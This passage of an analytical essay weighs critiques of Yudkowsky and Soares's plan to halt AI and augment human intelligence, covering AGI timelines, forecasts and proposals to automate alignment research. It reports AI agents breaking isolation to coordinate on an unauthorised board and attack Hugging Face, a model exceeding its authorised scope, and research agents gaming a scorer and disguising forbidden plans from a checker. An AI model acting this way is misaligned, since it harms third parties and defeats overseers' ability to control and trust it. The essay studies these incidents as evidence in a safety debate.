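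Bensinger's reply shows that Soares, at least in 2022, did not think alignment was too hard for humans to solve. But this makes the need for augmentation less clear. If the problem is that people are doing normal science in the wrong order, a long halt would let them do more of it in the right order. If too few people work on the hard parts, someone could try to persuade or pay more people to do so. Soares also has to claim that neither would be enough, and he sounds less sure of that in his 2022 essay than on the book's website three years later.

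Dai also worried about MIRI's credibility. If the next few years brought apparent progress on alignment, real or fake, the public would conclude that MIRI had been wrong, and everyone else calling for a pause might suffer by association. Another reader thought MIRI should report what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it proves mistaken. Bensinger said he had already drafted almost the same answer, and added that MIRI would acknowledge real, major progress as a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. That is a fair commitment, but MIRI would still have to decide which progress is real.

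### Telling real work from bogus work

Yudkowsky claims that academic institutions cannot distinguish real alignment research from bogus research. This is a reason for pessimism even if a few people alive today are clever enough to find the answer, because the institutions might ignore them and fund someone else. Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob describes one way this might happen. MIRI's newsletter quoted his conclusion that the successful strategy in the field is to tackle easy problems instead of likely bottlenecks.

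Soares gives a related reason in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He writes that AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of cognition, but most today train enormous neural networks on huge amounts of data without trying to understand minds. He credits the people who study the insides of these networks with laying an important foundation for a future science. Until that science exists, though, nobody has a theory for judging a proposed solution.

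Dai pointed out that this claim also works against MIRI, because if civilisation cannot recognise good work on alignment, policymakers cannot recognise that MIRI is right about how hard alignment is. Bensinger answered that they don't need to. They need only learn that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time, all of which he thought much easier to learn than that a solution is generations away. This is a good argument for a halt, but the case for augmentation does depend on persuading policymakers that a solution is generations away, since a government that thought ordinary researchers would succeed during a halt would have no reason to wait for better ones.

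Lisa Thiergart, who dissented within MIRI, assumed that some institutions can judge evidence. She thought that technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, could persuade governments' scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, and that MIRI was well placed to provide those arguments. In the outside commenter's account of physics, the experts also eventually recognise the new idea.

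Researchers may have the same difficulty as bureaucracies. One LessWrong reader asked whether anybody had read all of Yudkowsky's writing and understood how he would tackle alignment, since someone who had worked as a MIRI researcher for about eight years seemed to have misunderstood a major part of it. If Yudkowsky's idea of real work is so hard to explain, officials are not much to blame for failing to apply it.

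Augmentation alone would not remove this problem. If augmented researchers announced that they had solved alignment, ordinary officials would probably still have to decide whether to believe them and end the halt, though augmented people might explain themselves better or take over some of the institutions. Yudkowsky's complaint was about this civilisation "as it stands", so a critic could reasonably suggest changing how it funds and judges research, which might take less time than raising an augmented generation.

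### The safety record of 2026

The critics' case would be much stronger if today's researchers were visibly succeeding. In 2023 one alignment researcher, replying to Yudkowsky's arguments, thought they were doing fairly well. In his view, new capabilities had not made existing alignment methods useless and the problems looked like ordinary engineering, and he expected this to continue. AI systems have improved enormously since then, which has been a real test of his prediction, though not yet with a system clearly smarter than its makers.

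The most encouraging evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. The company was judging its own product, but the rating still has some value. It means that people of ordinary ability have built one of the most capable AI systems in the world and do not expect it to do serious harm by pursuing its own aims. Someone who took the old stories about wishes literally might have expected trouble well before AI became this capable.

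The rating is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A model's misalignment risk may be low because its aims are good, because it can't do much damage, or because people watch it closely enough to stop it. The last two reasons would not apply to a system that could outwit the people watching. Good behaviour from today's models also isn't strong evidence against the pessimists, because some of them expected it. One researcher who predicts that future AI will be ruthless argues that the same reasoning explains why today's language models mostly aren't ruthless.

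OpenAI's experience over the same summer was worse. On 20 July it found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

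The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents shows that a leading company's methods did not reliably keep capable agents within bounds, but people of present-day ability might still be able to develop better ones. OpenAI was competing with other companies and chose how much care to take, and the agents could get out partly because their isolation failed, which is an ordinary security problem. Researchers working through a long halt would face neither the competition nor a new model every few months. The attack is therefore better evidence for the halt than for augmentation. OpenAI could investigate and contain the agents afterwards, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such second chance with a superintelligence.

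In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company under heavy commercial pressure recognised a bad result and gave up a planned product, which counts against the view that present institutions can recognise nothing about alignment.

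But Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about recognising success, which is harder than recognising failure. Testers who see an agent do something it had no permission to do know that something is wrong. They learn less from seeing no problems, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently with more power or in a situation nobody thought to try. OpenAI's decision on Astra was a judgement that something was wrong, whereas Anthropic's low rating for Opus 5.5 partly depends on judgements that nothing was.

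Neither company's experience bears much on the conceptual breakthrough that the commenter of 2024 hoped for, and more than seven of the ten years they allowed remain. Researchers could give better evidence by predicting how a new kind of system will go wrong before anyone runs it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope augmented people will have this foresight. OpenAI learned about both the July attack and Astra's tendency to exceed its authority by running the models.

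## Critics who say it would come too late

Augmented researchers can help with alignment only if they start work before anyone builds a dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen says people very often object to reprogenetics for this reason, because they expect AGI within a decade or two, when the children would still be growing up. People who make this objection can fully agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how hard alignment is.

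### Adding up the years

Before reprogenetics could produce smarter researchers, scientists would have to develop a method that works, parents would have to use it, and the children would have to grow up and train as researchers. Nobody knows how long the first step would take. Benson-Tilsen's examples in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) assume five to twenty years. Pregnancy adds most of a year, and critics allow another 20 to 25 years for a baby to become a working researcher. If a serious effort began in 2026, the first augmented researchers would start work between about 2052 and 2072.

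Once grown, the children would still have to solve alignment. In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen imagined ten stages of inquiry, done one after another and averaging two years each. With a twenty-year childhood, alignment would be solved about forty years after the method was ready, or around 2076 if it was ready in 2036. Critics usually count only the years until the children are adults, so they estimate a shorter wait than Benson-Tilsen, the plan's leading supporter, did.

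One commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update thought that repeated embryo selection could work but would take decades or generations, far too slow to compete with the development of superintelligence, and concluded that "if we want safe AI, we have to slow AI development". A reader who replied to Benson-Tilsen on the Effective Altruism Forum also thought time was the biggest hurdle, and wrote that if AGI arrived within 15 years, human intelligence would lag behind at the most critical moment.

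The first commenter's conclusion is also Yudkowsky and Soares's first demand, so the objection barely weakens the plan as they present it. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to pursue augmentation whether or not governments agree to a halt.

The objection dates back at least to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. If parents could have started on Dai's 2011 plan immediately, the first children would now be about 14. Benson-Tilsen says he regrets spending the past decade on alignment instead of augmentation, and he warns that people who think in 2026 that it is too late may feel the same regret in ten years. This is a fair point about how easily people postpone slow projects, but on the shortest current forecasts even children born in 2012 would come too late.

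### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter again.

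The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

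Other people who follow AI closely were a little less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

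Ramez Naam disagrees with the method behind the shortest forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, Naam uses little data from Anthropic, whose acceleration changed the AI Futures Project's forecast, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. Progress might differ between the companies, or one set of measurements might be misleading.

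Forecasts from larger groups give later dates, though still early compared with the decades reprogenetics needs. In late July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published the most distant dates in June. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected it in 2050 if it came this century. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system has to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

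Only the forecasts from the institute's experts give reprogenetics much chance of working in time. Multiplying their figures gives roughly a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and another 40% chance that it arrives in the following fifty years. If the second 40% is spread evenly, augmented researchers who started work in 2052 would have a 58% chance of being ready before AGI, and those who started in 2072 would have a 42% chance. Under the shorter forecasts, augmented researchers would almost certainly be too late.

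### Benson-Tilsen's doubts about short timelines

Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. But he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will come that soon, and gives "more than 80%" as an example of too much confidence. He does not count the AI systems of 2026 as AGI. By AGI he means a system that can work out new ideas for itself and improve itself, which makes it likely to take over the world soon after someone builds it.

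He thinks current systems are good mainly at tasks with a lot of human training data. They have copied knowledge that people worked out, so their rapid improvement is little evidence that they can work things out themselves. He also doubts that using AI in AI research will bring AGI much closer, because he thinks it speeds up coding, while the most important research is limited by a lack of ideas.

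Benson-Tilsen defended these views in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with alignment researcher Abram Demski, who put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. Benson-Tilsen distinguished between copying an idea and originating it. A child, he said, works out what a chair is mostly alone and learns the word afterwards. Evolution went through an enormous search to produce minds that can do this, and he thinks researchers have found only a few of the ideas needed to make such minds.

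Demski had noticed that models' writing rose from elementary-school level in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human ability. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be odd, because models learn from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as he had written it, but pointed out that AI companies had already changed their methods twice. They first added training on human judgements of which answers are better, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. They then added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't depend on human ability in the same way. Demski saw no reason why companies wouldn't find more methods over the next few years.

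He also thought that AI systems with serious weaknesses could still be good enough to take over AI research and then help remove those weaknesses. He added that developers can learn by trial and error, which Benson-Tilsen counts in favour of augmentation. It is also a reason to expect AGI before the augmented children grow up.

Both men agreed that the language models they were discussing did badly on new problems. Demski could learn a lot about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by talking to one, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in an unfamiliar way. Those were older models, so this is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. METR's estimate is more recent and counts somewhat against Benson-Tilsen's view, because AI does seem to be speeding up AI research substantially. He could say that METR measured progress along the path companies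 were already following, which doesn't lead to AGI. If he is right, progress should eventually slow for lack of ideas, but the outside estimates of late 2026 don't clearly show this yet.

Demski also acknowledged that his own forecasts depended on whom he had been talking to. He expected superintelligence in some decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen or another sceptic, and in under ten years after talking with Kokotajlo. If a careful researcher's estimate can move that far, precise dates deserve less trust than they usually get. The long estimates are no more reliable than the short ones, though, and the whole range matters when people decide what to work on.

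### The odds he gives himself

Benson-Tilsen published his forecast for AGI in 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075. He disliked giving numbers and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding building AGI would take.

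Mother Jones (2026) reported that Benson-Tilsen put the odds at around 20% by 2050. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is not quite clear whether the 20% refers to AGI itself or to AGI turning against humanity. The difference is small for Benson-Tilsen, because he expects everyone to die if anyone builds AGI before alignment is solved. The figure is also consistent with his older odds of 40 to 45%, which come to between 14% and 27% by 2050 if spread evenly over their 45 years.

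Augmentation looks much more promising under his AGI forecast than under the AI Futures Project's. The first augmented researchers would be ready in 2052, and he thinks there is about an 80% chance that nobody will have built AGI by then. His support for reprogenetics therefore depends on his long timelines as well as his pessimism about alignment.

### What ten years are worth

He also argues that even if AGI is probably close and augmented researchers will most likely come too late, getting them sooner still reduces the risk, because doing so helps if AGI takes longer than expected.

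A short calculation shows how much. Let F(t) be the chance that dangerous AI has arrived by year t, and let T be the year when augmented researchers are ready. If the AI comes before T, they can't help. If it comes later, suppose they cut the chance of catastrophe by an amount r. Their expected benefit is r × [1 − F(T)], or r multiplied by the chance that they are in time. If they are ready Δ years sooner, the benefit becomes r × [1 − F(T − Δ)]. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from speeding augmentation up:

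gain = r × [F(T) − F(T − Δ)]

The part in brackets is the chance that dangerous AI arrives during the years saved.

For example, suppose T is 2070 and Δ is 10, so augmented researchers are ready in 2060 instead of 2070. This is roughly the difference between having a working method in 2036 and in 2046. Suppose also that r is 0.1, meaning these researchers lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Nobody has measured r, and Yudkowsky would presumably choose a higher number. Finally, assume that from 2026 on, dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived.

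A forecaster who gives it a 20% chance by 2050 then has a yearly hazard of about 0.9%, while one with a median of 2030 has a yearly hazard of about 16%. In the table, a halt reduces the hazard to zero until the year given, after which it returns to 16%.

| Forecast | Chance that dangerous AI arrives between 2060 and 2070 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2050, no halt | 6.5% | 0.65 |
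| Median of 2030, no halt | 0.23% | 0.02 |
| Median of 2030, halt until 2028 | 0.32% | 0.03 |
| Median of 2030, halt until 2046 | 7.3% | 0.73 |
| Median of 2030, halt until 2056 | 41% | 4.1 |

By the second forecaster's estimates, having the augmented researchers ten years sooner would help very little without a halt, because the chance of reaching 2060 without dangerous AI is less than 0.3%. With a halt until 2056, it would help a great deal, because the forecaster expects the danger to return just before the researchers would otherwise arrive. If the halt were certain to last until 2070, the gain would be zero because the researchers would be in time either way, though having them sooner might let governments end the halt earlier.

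Benson-Tilsen made a similar calculation in 2022, using a range of possible dates for the plan's success instead of a single year. He used a hazard of 5% a year, which he called pretty aggressive. On his assumptions, having a method in 5 years instead of 10 would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 would cut it by 3.2. These gains are large partly because he assumed that catastrophe was otherwise certain and that the augmented people would eventually succeed, and he said the numbers should be lower for both reasons. The gains also depend heavily on the hazard. Replacing his 5% with the 16% that corresponds to a four-year median reduces the 2.3 points to about 0.04.

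Assuming a constant hazard is unfair to him in one respect, because it makes a late arrival of AGI almost impossible for anyone with an early median, and few people's beliefs have that shape. Someone might think AGI will probably come by about 2030 but allow a 10% chance that current methods are missing something important. If they spread that 10% evenly between 2050 and 2090, the chance of AGI in the 2060s is at least 2.5%, and the gain is at least a quarter of a percentage point. This is more than ten times the gain in the second row of the table, though the median has hardly changed. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose answers imply about an 8% chance of AGI in the 2060s, the gain would be 0.8 points.

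The important question for someone with short timelines is therefore how likely it is that they are badly wrong. Benson-Tilsen's doubts about language models are more useful here than in the debate over the median forecast, because he only needs to persuade people that there is a reasonable chance AGI will take fifty years.

He also thinks the community makes a collective mistake about slow projects. If everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, each funder supports the few projects that look best on that assumption, and nobody supports projects that would help in thirty years, although the community as a whole would want some of them. A commenter on *broad timelines*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway, arguing that work aimed at the near future has more effect because fewer people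 are doing it, less will have changed by the time it matters, and an early AGI would be more dangerous.

The two views are partly compatible, since the commenter wrote "most people" and Benson-Tilsen is asking for a small share of the effort. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about 2027, also thinks a plan is bad if it has no fallback in case events take longer. But he says the same of plans that assume more time than that, and reprogenetics without a halt is one of them.

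### A halt lasting decades

One reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he hoped for long timelines or for a pause, and he answered "Both." In his view, bringing augmentation forward by a year is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year, because either gives the augmented researchers one more year's head start. But nobody expects more funding to make the children arrive thirty years sooner, so for people with short timelines, a halt would have to provide nearly all of the time needed.

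If augmented researchers started work between 2052 and 2072, the halt would have to last 26 to 46 years, plus however long they took to solve the problem. Based on the table, a 20-year halt might be enough to make it worth hurrying augmentation, but that would mostly depend on dangerous AI taking another decade or two to arrive after the halt ended.

This is far longer than anything the AI companies are discussing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He said he did not mean halting training or technical progress. In the table, a complete two-year halt raises the second forecaster's gain from 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

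Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Benson-Tilsen also asks what a pause should be used for, and wants people to have an answer before it ends. Amodei's answer is to study current models, which he considers an almost endless source of insight into alignment, and people with ordinary abilities can start on that immediately. Benson-Tilsen wants to raise a generation of smarter people. How long a halt each man needs depends on how much he thinks today's researchers can do.

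In November Amodei went further in one respect and asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely. He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. A thirty-year halt would be about 260 times as long as six weeks, but Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he considered the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

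What companies do voluntarily is a poor guide to what governments could enforce by treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so international limits on a dangerous technology can last long enough for a child to grow up and have a career. But India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which is now a member, have tested nuclear weapons since then. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive even one country building superintelligence. The halt they propose would therefore have to work better than the nuclear treaty for a comparable period.

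A halt of this length would also test Yudkowsky's claim that ordinary researchers would fail even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. If he is right, governments would learn this at about the time the first augmented children were ready to work. He and the critics who think he has given up too soon could ask for a halt without first settling their argument, although reprogenetics would have to begin early to be useful.

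### Augmenting adults instead

Some people hope to avoid the long wait by augmenting adults who already know the subject. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update thought that several unexplored methods might be fairly cheap and quick to develop, and guessed that brain interfaces that don't require surgery would be the easiest and fastest.

For people with short timelines, adult augmentation would be worth far more than reprogenetics if it came early enough. For the forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2030, and assuming no halt, augmented researchers who were ready in 2040 would have about a 9% chance of being in time and would reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points. Researchers who were ready in 2070 would reduce it by only 0.005 points. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, the same thirty-year delay would shrink the reduction only from 8.8 points to 6.6. These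 comparisons assume that augmented adults would be as able as children born through reprogenetics, which even supporters doubt.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with the logic. He says he would probably drop reprogenetics and join a project to augment adults if someone started one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He doesn't expect that to happen, and he thinks adult augmentation would probably also take decades without it.

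His main reason is the lack of data. Reprogenetics can copy variants from people already alive, whereas an experiment on an adult brain might take a year to produce information about one volunteer. Even then the result could mislead, because people improve at intelligence tests with practice, and a real gain might take years to show while the person developed new ways of thinking. Researchers can test a treatment's safety on animals, but animals are little help in finding out whether it makes people cleverer. Researchers would also have to try many treatments in succession, and each improved one might take months or years to develop.

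He also expects adult brain editing and brain interfaces to attract less money, because they would not appeal to parents who want healthy children. Their markets are much smaller, mostly people with particular illnesses. He thinks brain emulation would take longer than reprogenetics.

Some of these reasons are less convincing than others. Living people show what variants do in ordinary combinations, but nobody has seen a person with hundreds of deliberately chosen ones, so reprogenetics would also need a long experiment. Donors could ease the shortage of money, particularly if they thought AGI was close. But he is right that no adult method has a clear path to large gains. Even GeneSmith and kman, who had chosen adult editing to save time, had turned to embryos by 2025.

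## Critics who say AI systems could do the same work sooner

Augmentation is a way to get better alignment researchers. AI companies hope to build AI systems that do the research instead, and they expect to have them long before a child conceived today finishes school. People who trust that plan think Yudkowsky and Soares are proposing a slower and more expensive way to get the same work done.

### OpenAI's plan, "but worse"

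In the LessWrong comments on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a post about how Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano differ over AI risk, Yudkowsky said his message to humanity was "back off and augment", not back off and solve the problem with a clever theory. One commenter replied that this was basically OpenAI's alignment plan, "but worse". The commenter, who was optimistic about OpenAI's plan, thought Yudkowsky had unknowingly reinvented it with humans in place of AI.

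Yudkowsky already knew about OpenAI's plan. Rob Bensinger had earlier written a post for him and Soares that praised the company for publishing it, because they thought it very important for such a company to have a plan and make it public. They disagreed with the plan itself, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky had therefore rejected using AI for this work before he recommended making humans smarter, and the dispute is over whether he had good reasons.

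One commenter argued that if augmented people could be relied on to share everyone else's values, supervising AI helpers should be far easier, because people can control AI more easily than they can control each other. The commenter reasoned that society would accept ways of controlling a machine that it would never accept for a person, and that the incentives to control machines are much stronger. Engineers can also retrain a model or run it through the same test a thousand times, which nobody could do to a child.

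### Presumed aligned or presumed intelligent

Another reader answered that the two plans are quite different. Augmentation's advocates presume that humans are aligned and want to make them more intelligent, which is a problem in biology, while the companies presume that AI systems are intelligent and try to align them, which is a problem in computer science.

The two plans fail in different ways, which is a good reply to the charge that Yudkowsky merely swapped one helper for another. A failed attempt to raise intelligence usually leaves a person no smarter than before, whereas a failed attempt to align a very capable AI system leaves a very capable system that isn't aligned.

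But the reply depends on the presumption about humans, which the first commenter attacked by citing another writer's argument. That writer thought the real disagreement was over how far anyone can trust a complex system that nobody can take apart and analyse. If AI can hardly be trusted at all, the writer argued, the same should be true of people with IQs above 300 who still have ordinary drives for status.

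A defender of Yudkowsky's position distinguished between good outputs and good intentions. On the pessimists' view, language models produce good outputs through internal processes that have nothing to do with caring about people, so nobody knows what a much smarter model would do. Humans do care about each other to some extent, and the defender expected them to keep caring unless someone radically rearranged their brains.

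The presumption is strongest for people whose genes or brains differ only slightly from those of people already alive, but those people would help least with alignment. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is beyond anyone whose character has ever been observed. AI developers face a similar trade-off, since a weaker AI system is easier to trust but less useful.

Most of this reply fails if augmentation changes people's values. In his 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that enhanced human labour would then be much less useful. He adds that even ordinary human motives may not be enough. He thinks people live fairly safely among other people largely because society limits what any individual can do, and he sees little history of humans turning down power when they could seize it. He also notes that humans are not very "corrigible",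 meaning willing to let others correct them or switch them off. Developers might even find it easier to give the motives they want to an AI than to a human, because they work on the AI's motives so actively.

Augmentation would have one advantage even if the augmented people's values changed. Augmented children would grow up over two decades, in small numbers and among people who knew them, and they could not copy themselves, so others would have time to notice if something went wrong. But this advantage comes from slowness, and an AI company that introduced its systems slowly and in small numbers would gain some of it too.

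The reply also weakens if AI helpers don't need to be superintelligent, because the companies could then get help before aligning a superintelligence. They would need a system that is about as good at alignment research as the best humans and isn't working against them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such a system could be safe. According to Carlsmith, they think serious research requires a mind to keep asking what it is trying to do and why, and an AI that asks this may conclude that it wants something other than what its makers intended. Carlsmith points out that this is a strong prediction about what kinds of science harmless AI systems will be able to do.

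### Carlsmith's comparison

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares three ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. Present-day humans could do all the work themselves. They could build what the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (from the business term "minimum viable product"), meaning AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Or they could obtain enhanced human labour, by brain emulation or some other means, to do the work.

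Carlsmith argues that the route through an alignment MVP, an AI that can do expert alignment research, is open whenever the humans-only route is. An aligned superintelligence could do that research, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Humans might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to go any further. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans alone, and he now thinks that was the wrong question.

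Even if Yudkowsky is right that ordinary researchers would fail, they might be able to build a machine that succeeds. A machine only as good as the best humans would speed up the work, but Carlsmith thinks the argument is most convincing if the machine is somewhat better than they are.

Enhanced human labour is valuable in his framework if humans can't build even an alignment MVP. Humans would probably have to give an AI something like human values first, whereas enhanced people might already have them. He therefore supports cautious and ethical work on enhancement. But he asks people who think an alignment MVP would not be enough to explain why enhanced humans would do better. Saying that enhanced people would be cleverer is a weak answer, since AI systems can also become cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue that enhanced people would be more trustworthy than AI systems of the same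 ability, which again depends on the presumption about human values.

Carlsmith's main worry about enhancement is that it would take too much "capability restraint", his term for slowing or stopping AI development, particularly if AI arrives soon and improves quickly. Enhanced people, other than brain emulations, would also think at human speed, and nobody could copy them or read and edit their minds as engineers can with a model. But he thinks that if the world could manage extreme restraint, it would make sense to get as far as possible with the most trustworthy labour, and enhanced humans might then be preferable to AI. Carlsmith and MIRI therefore disagree more about whether governments will stop AI for long enough to produce enhanced people than about the merits of such people.

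MIRI's plan requires AI development to stop now, whereas the companies' plan requires it to continue at least until an AI can do expert alignment research, and then preferably to slow down while that AI works. If governments halted development in 2026, people who preferred to use AI for this research would have only 2026 systems to work with.

Carlsmith also suggests, in *AI for AI safety*, that AI labour could help produce enhanced humans. Biology is a narrower subject than alignment, and Yudkowsky has said that AI systems working on alignment would have to understand many dangerous subjects, including human psychology, computer security and AI design. He considered using AI to find treatments that would make adults smarter, but thought even this would probably kill everyone, because a very smart system that understands biology is not safe. Carlsmith agrees that narrower work is safer, other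 things being equal. But developers already train frontier models on internet text that covers the dangerous subjects, and he thinks the extra risk of using these models for alignment is worth taking.

The reader who told Benson-Tilsen that time was the biggest hurdle preferred to align AI first and then use it to develop augmentation, which they thought would be faster and safer. Augmentation would then come too late to help solve alignment.

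### What automated researchers did in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the kind of alignment work that is easiest to score. Each team of five agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault in a small, openly available model. The ten faults included deception, power seeking, claims a source does not support, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

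The agents began with a shared survey of the literature. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results, and they kept trying for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

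share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the numbers together, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

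The best methods reduced all ten faults. For each fault, they also did better than the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to test parts of their system, the complete system achieved only 23% to 29% of the possible improvement.

They also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for the same benchmarks. The humans' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

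The contest was unequal, so these figures do not establish that AI is already the better and cheaper alignment researcher. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say it is not a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with humans choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods and humans refining them. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

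Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that checked it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

They also ran a small version of what the companies hope to do, using one frontier model to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on their measure of alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the two models were almost equally capable. The experiment is encouraging evidence for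 small steps between models, but it doesn't show that a long series of such steps would end in an aligned superintelligence.

All of this work began with a known fault and a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues leave out problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which Alice couldn't solve in Wentworth's story, because nobody has a benchmark for whether a solution works. Wentworth might object that they have found a way to do Bob's work for $4 an hour. That objection is unfair if a large share of alignment turns out to be reducing known faults, but reasonable if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that most of the difficulty lies elsewhere.

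AI agents did much worse on open research questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, studied the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was unrelated to alignment. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

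They rejected both. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

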